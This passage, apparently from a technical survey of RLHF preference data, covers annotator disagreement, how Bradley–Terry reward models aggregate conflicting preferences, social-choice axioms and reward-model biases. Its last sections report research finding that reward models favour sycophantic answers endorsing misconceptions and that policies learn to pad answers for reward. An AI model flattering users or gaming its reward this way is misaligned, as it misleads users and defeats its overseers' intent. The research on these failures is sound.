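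A bigger problem is that the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text, without asking the annotators, and coded only pairs on which people disagreed. Most pairs of responses differ in length, whether or not annotators care about it. Measuring how much disagreement length causes would require knowing how often similar differences appear in pairs on which everyone agreed. The analysis gives a believable list of things people disagree about, but it can't reliably show how much disagreement comes from taste and how much from error.

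### Who the annotators are

If annotators' tastes differ, the labels depend on whom the developer hires. Of the 21 annotators who answered Stiennon and colleagues' survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino and about 85% had a degree. HelpSteer2 used only annotators based in the United States. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to running a survey, in which a narrow sample biases the result. It recommends publishing each annotator's answers, as HelpSteer2's makers did after first releasing only averages.

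*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the source of the inconsistently rated greetings, drew on a much wider group of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They included samples of about 300 people each from the US and the UK that roughly matched the census. Participants talked to 21 models about subjects of their choice, including their values and controversial issues, and rated the replies without guidelines on what makes a good one.

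People largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 on average on a 100-point scale. They were much more divided about whether a model should reflect their values, for which ratings averaged 54 and varied widely. Model rankings also differed between groups. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. In the US sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown with three randomly chosen others.

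Some of these shifts may be noise, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. Groups may also differ partly because people wrote their own prompts and asked about different things. Different prompts can't be the whole explanation, since participants who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still had different preferences. The sample was also limited, since everyone spoke English and participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

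If people's preferences were very different and stable, a model tuned to each person should clearly beat one tuned on everyone's ratings together. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by bringing back 530 participants after two years for blind conversations. They preferred both kinds of tuned model to an untuned one, but tuning to the individual added very little over tuning on everyone's ratings. People may have more in common than the rankings suggest, each person may have supplied too few ratings to learn from, or the original replies may have been too similar to reveal differences in preference.

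### When the responses are too alike

Two people judging replies to someone who is grieving may appear to agree even if one would prefer a reply that draws on faith and the other a secular one. If every reply on offer is secular, both may choose the warmest.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparisons between equally religious responses can't reveal how much a person values religiousness, no matter how many are collected. Suppose part of a person's score for a response is w × f, where f is how religious the response is and w is how much the person values that. The model predicts the person's choice only from the difference between the two responses' scores, to which this part contributes w × (f_A − f_B). When both responses are equally religious, that contribution is zero whatever w is.

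*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) measured how often this happens by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose among a standard model response and three that the researchers had prepared to express different values. The analysis used two dimensions from research on global values: traditional and religious versus secular values, and "survival" (economic and physical security) versus individual self-expression.

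People's choices varied widely in every country, but the English answers of 21 language models were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's scores. Candidate responses are usually sampled independently from a model. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled this way contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, didn't reliably help.

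The researchers' solution was negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They used a simple prompt asking one model to write four responses at once, representing "diverse values". Because each response is conditioned on the earlier ones, the model can make them different. The share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%.

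They then tested whether models could learn a preference for each kind of value through training. They used PRISM's prompts with three sets of responses: independent samples from one model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from one model. With the first two sets, the finetuned models beat their starting versions about as often as expected by chance. With the negatively correlated samples, they won about 70–90% of the time. This shows that comparisons between negatively correlated samples carry information about values that the other comparisons lack. But GPT-4o, not people, chose the preferred responses and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that users would like the resulting models better.

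The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts. PRISM had only one person per prompt, so Community Alignment shows disagreement much more directly. Its disagreement rates will still depend partly on the sampling method, which deliberately offers people contrasting choices.

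### When guidelines conflict

Written guidelines can settle some disagreements, but they usually contain several aims that can conflict. Stiennon and colleagues told annotators to consider whether a summary captured the essence of a post, whether it was clear and accurate, and several other qualities. They gave earlier items more weight but said there were no firm rules for trading them off. In one example, the writer of a post was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without a mother. One summary covered more of the post but wrongly said that the writer had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the fear of crying and offending a future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the first summary and three chose the second.

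Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare this freedom to the discretion of judges, who must weigh legal principles against each other. They took 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had GPT-4o decide which of two responses better followed each one, if either did. The response pairs came from two safety datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF.

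The principles conflicted on 15–20% of pairs. In these cases, HH-RLHF's annotators most often favored the principles against conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least often those for helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though they didn't favor any principle every time. This ordering came from the annotators' choices, and nobody had written it down, but it isn't surprising for data about avoiding harm.

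Annotators also went against the principles when the principles did not conflict. Where at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, they chose the other response 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper calls such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The principles came from a different project, and GPT-4o judged which response they favoured. Other language models also departed from its judgements on HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. The analysis also cannot separate inconsistent annotators from annotators with different priorities, because HH-RLHF pools the choices of 115 people without identifying them.

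### What stricter guidelines achieve

The clearest evidence on stricter guidelines comes from labelling hate speech, a simpler task than comparing responses. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
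|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

A short definition made no real difference to agreement, and people given one seem to have fallen back on their own views. Detailed guidelines raised agreement greatly by having everyone apply the same belief. The experiment provides no evidence that people's own views of the posts moved closer together.

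Guidelines for preference pairs would have to cover far more, including how to weigh caution against helpfulness and detail against brevity. The nearest comparable result is from Stiennon and colleagues, whose researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. But those researchers shared a goal, and discussing each case is impractical for tens of thousands of pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that even with a structured protocol, some preferences remained "inherently ill-defined or non-universal".

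Whether higher agreement is better depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles in which annotators extend the developer's judgement, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. OpenAI's InstructGPT team took the first approach. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected annotators partly for agreement with the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75%. Anthropic's team let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement.

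When annotators stand in for the developer, disagreement is a sign of mistakes or unclear guidelines, and kappa is a reasonable check on quality. If they are supposed to represent the public, a low kappa may accurately show that the public is divided, and removing dissenters would distort the data. Coyne adds that instructions often leave the role unclear. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but were not told whether to go by company policy, public opinion or their own judgement. Some of the disagreement in preference data may therefore come from annotators judging by different standards.

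Filtering out annotators who disagree may not help, even if a developer wants a single standard. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model did not improve when they left out annotators with lower agreement rates.

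## How a single score handles people who disagree

Suppose annotators compare three answers to the same question: A is long, B is medium and C is short. Sixty per cent of the annotators like detail and rank A over B over C. The other 40 per cent prefer something shorter and rank B over C over A. They all judge carefully and always choose according to their rankings. A reward model must still give each answer a single score.

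Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to both B and C. If annotators compare every pair equally often, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can still give B the highest score.

### Why the compromise wins

Training changes the scores until no further change lowers the loss. At that point, the slope of the loss with respect to A's score is zero:

[σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.6] + [σ(r_A − r_C) − 0.6] = 0.

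Each bracket is the share of comparisons the model predicts A will win minus the share A actually wins. A's predicted shares against B and C must add up to 1.2, its actual total, but neither bracket has to be zero on its own. B wins 40% of the time against A and every time against C, so its predicted shares must add up to 1.4. C's must add up to 0.4. The scores that meet all three conditions are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, or the same numbers with any constant added to all three.

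| Comparison | Share who really choose the first answer | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the wrong majority for A against B. No scores could match all three real shares, because under the Bradley–Terry model, if A usually beats B and B always beats C, then A must almost always beat C. The fit therefore spreads the error over the three pairs.

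Total wins determine the order in other cases too. If we credit each response with half a win against itself, all responses face the same list of opponents. The expected wins of a response with score t are then the sum of σ(t − r) over every score r on the list. This sum rises with t, so a response with more real wins must have a higher score. Ranking options by total wins is a voting rule called the Borda count.

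*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this result for reward models with "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the model's input, such as who is answering. It also gives a similar three-option example. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wrote before Bradley and Terry.

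The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that each response's score can vary independently of the others. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons per prompt and use the same parameters for all prompts, so their scores can follow the Borda order only roughly.

Training a policy magnifies small differences in score. With β at 0.1, the gap of 0.31 multiplies the odds of B against A by about 21. A policy that started out equally likely to give either answer would end up giving B about 95% of the time, even though most people prefer A.

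### How the choice of pairs decides the winner

If annotators never compare B with C, the model can match the shares for the other two pairs exactly. A then scores 0.41 more than each of the others, and B and C tie, even though everyone prefers B to C. B's score rises as comparisons of B with C become more common, and B overtakes A once B is compared with C more than a third as often as A is compared with each of them. So the winner depends partly on which pairs the developer showed people.

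Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce several versions of one answer. Suppose the candidates included four versions of A that people liked equally. Each version would win an average of 2.7 comparisons against the other five responses, and B would win 2.6, so A, the long answer, would come first. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) report in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that suitably reweighting the loss can remove this sensitivity.

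Many developers collect several labels per pair and, as routine data cleaning, keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A now wins instead of the response that won under the Borda count.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win with 1.2. This matters more for feedback from the public than for feedback from paid annotators, who have little stake in the outcome.

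### What comparisons don't record

B could be the right winner, since it is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% of people like A least. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, which critics see as favouring bland answers over distinctive ones. Whether B is better than A depends on how strongly people feel, which a choice between two responses doesn't record.

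Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. For a minority, the information could determine whether they can afford college. The reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out, although including it would help the minority far more than it would inconvenience the majority.

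Even unlimited comparisons can't always show which response is better on average. Suppose response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so comparisons can't distinguish them. This proof assumes that people always choose the response they value more.

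Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the learned reward ranks responses by their average value if people's deviations from that average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. The two rankings can differ when some responses divide people more than others do.

### How far average welfare can fall short

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how bad the result can be. They define distortion as the average value people get from the best possible policy divided by the average value they get from the trained one, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that people in that population get, on average, half the value they could have had.

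In their model, each person values a response at some u between 0 and 1. A person chooses A over B with probability σ(s(u_A − u_B)), where s is the same for everyone and determines how reliably people choose the response they value more. Someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 73% of the time when s is 1, and 99.3% of the time when s is 5.

Some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited data. In one example, s = 5, 20% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, and the other 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always choose A, and the majority choose it 38% of the time, so A wins about half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other responses are also even, because everyone is indifferent between them. The data therefore can't distinguish A from the rest, even though its average value is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08. With many responses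 to choose from, any method will probably miss A, and people will get about 40% of the value they could have had.

If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

This is 1.08 for s = 1, 2.5 for s = 5 and 5 for s = 10. Without a limit on KL divergence, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number, which is 1.17, 6.4 and 25 for the same values of s. These results assume that the reward model can give each response any score and that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from the same distribution.

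With a KL limit, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with s. In the constructed example, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response that the policy can hardly ever produce under the limit. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misranks the two responses the policy can produce. The example requires comparison data very different from the reference policy's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the comparison data matches those responses.

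Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest possible distortion with or without a KL limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons, and it uses no scores. In the example with long, medium and short answers, this policy always gives A, which 40% of people like least. That can happen because the guarantee covers only the average across people. All of these bounds describe worst cases, so how much value a typical population loses has to be measured empirically.

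### Which voting axioms the fit breaks

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, tests voting rules against axioms, which are properties that any reasonable rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of them to reward models:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everyone prefers one response to another, it should get the higher score.
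- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if a single ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores should produce that ranking.

The worked example violates majority consistency because the majority ranks the responses A, B, C, but the scores put B first. The scores do put B above C, as everyone does. A Bradley–Terry fit always preserves unanimous preferences like this one when it can give each response any score and has comparisons of every pair.

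Ge and colleagues showed that both axioms can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, even if each person's preferences are also given by such a sum and everyone ranks every response. The result holds for a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain how a reward model can reverse a preference that everyone shares. Suppose a person gives feature 1 a weight of 0.1 and feature 2 a weight of 1. Response P has feature values (1, 0), Q has (0, 0) and R has (−0.01, 0.01). The person values them at 0.1, 0 and 0.009, so they prefer R to Q. Suppose also that the overall size of the model's weights is limited to 1. P differs from the other two mainly on feature 1, so two of the three comparisons depend almost entirely on that feature. The loss is lowest when nearly all the weight is on feature 1, which puts R slightly below Q. Real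 training may not set such a limit, but disagreement can also restrict the weights, since a large score gap on a disputed pair raises the loss when some people choose the other response.

A more flexible model doesn't necessarily help. In the table, "no" means that some datasets break the axiom, not that all do.

| Scores the model can produce | Always keeps unanimous preferences? | Always keeps the majority's ranking? |
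|---|---|---|
| Any score for each response | Yes | No |
| Weighted sums of fixed features | No | No |
| Polynomials of any fixed degree | No | No |
| Networks with one hidden layer, fixed width and bounded parameters | No | Not covered by the theorem |
| Weighted sums, with comparisons spread evenly in every direction and of equal length | Yes, under further assumptions | No |

The last row suggests choosing comparisons more carefully, though evenly spread comparisons are an idealisation. These theorems also don't cover a large network that learns its own features. Unanimity matters little with hundreds of annotators, who rarely all agree, but it matters more when a developer scores responses against a few written principles. Without it, a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another could earn a higher reward.

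Some evidence suggests that violations occur in real data. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, fitted weighted-sum rewards to a dataset of human preferences about deliberation. A method that directly penalised violations of the two axioms produced 16% fewer violations than the Bradley–Terry loss. Most violations therefore remained, perhaps because a weighted sum can produce only some of the possible rankings.

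### What reward models predict when annotators disagree

Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to two responses that divide people evenly. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which they had analysed the causes of disagreement. They trained reward models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and evaluated them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

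On MultiPref pairs where no annotator opposed the majority's choice, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average 79% probability of being preferred. On pairs that most annotators called ties, the average was still 66%, though ideally it would be 50%. Training on every annotator's label instead lowered these averages to 67% and 58%.

The reward models were generally about as decisive on diverging pairs as on agreed ones, but a model that predicted HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5 responded somewhat to disagreement. Its predicted ratings for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on diverging pairs and 0.86 on ties. But on diverging pairs where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34 points, larger than for diverging pairs overall.

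### Predicting a distribution of scores

One alternative is to predict how widely people's judgements of a response vary. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s.d. for each response, and treats a person's score as a random draw from that normal distribution. The predicted probability that someone prefers A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s.d._A² + s.d._B²)),

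where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, as before. The method needs only ordinary preference pairs, but these say little about the spread. If 60% of people choose A, the mean gap could be 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or 1 with a combined spread of 4. Only comparisons with other responses can help separate these cases.

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to match the share of annotators who made each judgment. A score difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a model to predict the distribution of ratings from 1 to 5. A response counts as divisive if this model predicts that both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

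AUROC measures how well each model detects strong disagreement. It is the chance that the model ranks a random pair with strong disagreement as more divisive than a random pair without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
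| Mean and spread, choices only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over ratings | Not tested | Not tested | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The single-score models did slightly worse than guessing at detecting disputed pairs, possibly because responses that differ a lot produce both large score gaps and strong opposing reactions. Predicting a distribution over ratings raised AUROC on HelpSteer2 to 0.648, which is 0.16 above the best single-score model. The distributional model was still a weak detector, and it was about two percentage points less accurate at predicting choices. Training it also requires several annotators per pair, although it can then flag disputed pairs that have only one label.

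Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread to make a reward model more cautious. The cautious versions score a response by its 1st percentile, a value that 99% of its predicted distribution exceeds. The training data combined labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, without marking which was which. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data so that the type of prompt wouldn't reveal which kind of label it had. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot.

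| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
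| Ten score levels, by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since the distributional models did worse than a single-score model when judged by their means. But cautious scoring penalises any response that divides people, including an unusual poem or a blunt but accurate answer. It works best when the objectors are usually right, as they often are about harmful requests. The tests scored fixed pairs of responses and didn't train a policy.

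*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes another way to predict a distribution. A language model assigns a probability to each rating a response could get on a fixed scale. For a preference pair, the method adds up the probabilities of all rating combinations in which the chosen response has the higher rating, and training raises that total. The distribution can have two peaks, so it can distinguish a divisive response from one that has the same average rating but isn't divisive. On a scale of 1 to 9, for example, one response might have an even chance of a 1 or a 9, while another is certain to get a 5, and both would average 5.

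The method can learn from ordinary preference pairs, and developers can add labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" to tie the ratings to absolute quality. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model, though the two started from different language models. Accuracy doesn't show whether the two peaks correspond to real groups of people, and without other data, many different distributions often fit the same preference pairs.

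### Objectives for groups

A distribution shows that people disagree but not who prefers what. If developers know which group each person belongs to, they can fit a separate reward for each group. A max-min objective then trains the policy to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. Suppose each person in the worked example gets 2 points for their first choice, 1 for their second and 0 for their third. The best max-min policy gives A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time, so both groups average 1.33 points.

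The result would be the same if the groups made up 99% and 1% of the population, which gives very small groups a lot of influence. Bradley–Terry scores also have no fixed zero, so comparing them between groups is hard to justify, and preference data can't establish which group is worst off.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) avoid this by comparing each group's outcome only with the best that a single policy could do for that group. The developer names the groups in advance, and they can overlap. The algorithm keeps a set of response probabilities for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the probabilities for that user's groups, asks the user for one comparison and updates those groups' probabilities. The trained policy can then give different groups different answers, so in the worked example it could give everyone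 their first choice.

The number of users required grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If that group makes up 1% of users, about ten times as many users are needed in total as if it made up 10%. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 (about 93% of the best achievable value), compared with 1.28 (about 78%) under ordinary Nash learning.

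Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing answers to any prompt, and the theory covers only one prompt with a fixed list of responses. The system must also know which groups each user belongs to. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if group membership doesn't help predict what people prefer, the worst-case guarantee is no better than with a single policy for everyone.

### Rewards conditioned on the user

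A reward model can also take information about the individual as input, such as a profile, written instructions or earlier choices. The training loss stays the same, but the input now includes some of the hidden context, so the same response can get different scores for different people. If someone has repeatedly chosen short answers, the model can score the next short answer higher for that person without lowering the score of long answers for everyone else.

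The main difficulty is collecting enough data about each person. Suppose someone prefers short answers and picks the shorter one in 80% of comparisons that test this preference. The majority result of five such comparisons will then identify the preference correctly 94% of the time. But people have many preferences, and most comparisons involve several at once. A model can use data from similar users, but it may then replace an individual's preferences with a stereotype. The model also needs personal information that some users would rather not share.

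### Keeping several acceptable answers

When several responses are acceptable, there may be no need to choose the best one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses, which three people judged. If a prompt asked when Malaysia became independent, for example, a person might accept both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by at least two of the three people, so keeping only the top response would discard one that a majority accepted.

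Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support, which is close to the 79% observed. The study therefore shows that people often accept more than one answer, but the 79% figure isn't evidence that the answers reflect different cultural perspectives. Chua and colleagues also collected written reasons, which provide better evidence on that point.

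They didn't train a reward model, but a reward model could give every acceptable response the same score. A policy trained with the standard objective would then keep the reference policy's relative probabilities for those responses. This scoring requires several people to judge each response separately. It also discards differences in quality above the threshold, so a developer using best-of-N sampling couldn't choose between an adequate answer and an excellent one. A majority threshold would still drop answers that only a minority accepts.

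### The case for one shared score

A single score is simpler to train, test and correct than separate rewards for each group or user. Every label contributes to the same estimate, and a developer who finds a flaw can fix it for everyone. Each separate reward is trained on less data, and errors that affect only a few people are harder to find.

Some standards should also be the same for everyone. A false statement about a drug's side effects is no better when the reader wants it to be true. Participants in the PRISM study largely agreed that accuracy matters, and later tuning of models to individuals added little. Giving more weight to intense preferences also has risks, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

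Personalised rewards may also encourage flattery. If people tend to approve of answers that agree with them, a reward fitted to one person's choices will favour that person's opinions. Pooling data from people on opposite sides of an issue cancels out some of this effect, because they approve of opposite answers. But a shared score offers only partial protection, because people on both sides may like compliments.

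These arguments are strongest for accuracy and safety, and weaker for length, format and tone, where one person's preference rarely harms anyone else. A developer could therefore use a shared score for accuracy and safety and let users adjust the style. The boundary isn't always clear, since a user who asks for shorter answers may lose a warning they needed.

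## Surface features that reward models mistake for quality

Although some people do prefer long answers, a reward model can learn to favour them even if nobody cares about length. Annotators may choose an answer because it covers more, and answers that cover more tend to be longer. The label records only which answer they chose, so the reward model may learn to score length instead of coverage.

### How a correlation becomes a reward

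In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the labels in three public datasets favor the longer response. They also trained a reward model on each dataset. The last column shows how strongly each model's scores rose with length among eight responses to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Accuracy of "pick the longer" | Accuracy of the reward model | Correlation of score with length |
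|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (general questions) | Annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack (technical questions) | Upvotes on a website | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD (conversation) | A model told to write better and worse replies | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

On the Stack dataset, a reward model could do better than guessing by using only which response was longer. Scoring the longer response 0.39 higher would lower its average loss from 0.693 to 0.675. Training therefore pushes the model towards favouring longer responses, whether or not length is why people upvoted the answers.

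Comparisons alone may not reveal why one answer was preferred to another. Suppose a reward model computes a score as a × coverage + b × length, and the winner in every pair is one unit ahead on both. The predictions then depend only on a + b, so a model that rewards only coverage fits the data exactly as well as one that rewards only length. Only pairs that separate the two features can help, such as a short, complete answer against a long, padded one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that this ambiguity doesn't go away as the dataset grows.

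Mistaking length for coverage does little harm when longer answers also cover more. But a policy trained on the reward model's scores can learn to write longer answers that cover no more, because padding an answer is easier than improving it.

### Length

A correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT is surprisingly high given that the longer response won only 55.7% of the time. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair. Its confidence stayed close to zero on most pairs, so it was learning little from them. Most of the pairs on which it became confident fit the rule that longer responses are better, and most of its confident mistakes also followed that rule. A small number of easy pairs may therefore have strongly influenced the model.

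The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, the policy trained on this formula beat the supervised model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for a policy trained on the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. Language models judged the answers and may favour length themselves, but picking the longest of eight samples won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though those answers were longer than the formula-trained policy's.

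Developers have since tried to remove length bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer averaging 184 words, a correct one averaging 171, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. The oldest model did no better than chance at distinguishing the unpadded correct answer from the incorrect one, but usually scored the padded correct answer above the incorrect one. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and padding the correct answer made them more likely to score the incorrect one higher.

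One of these newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, still tended to give somewhat higher scores to longer responses on a general benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27, though the longer responses may have been better. A reward model can penalise length on one kind of prompt and reward it on another, so a single figure for length bias can be misleading.

### Formatting and other habits of style

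In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated one feature at a time. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate the feature, for example by turning prose into a list, and then rewrite the result without it, so that both versions in each pair were rewrites. Reward models and people judged the same pairs.

In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two responses was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. The paper reports that the models chose the structured version in 89.5% of the controlled pairs. People preferred the structured versions about as often as the models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs, so the models' high rate does not by itself indicate a serious bias.

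The reward models did much worse on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with the majority of people on more than half of the pairs. In the training data, annotators only slightly favored jargon, choosing the more technical response 54.4% of the time. Averaged over the study's five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

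*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data could give a reward model a significant preference for a format. Reward models also respond to less obvious features of style. Fein and colleagues found weak correlations, about 0.1 on average, between a response's score and how closely it resembled the writing of a particular language model.

### Agreement with the user

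Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

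The team then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer endorsing the misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The second comparison is fairer, because the plain corrections may have lost partly because they gave no details. Both tests were demanding, since each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under a similar reward model.

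Agreement isn't always flattery, because sometimes the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both how far a response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which both responses agreed with the user equally.

| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen response agreed less | Chosen response agreed more, without ties |
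|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. For instance, the preference was clear on valid factual claims. On invalid claims about morality and relationships, the more agreeable response won more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment.

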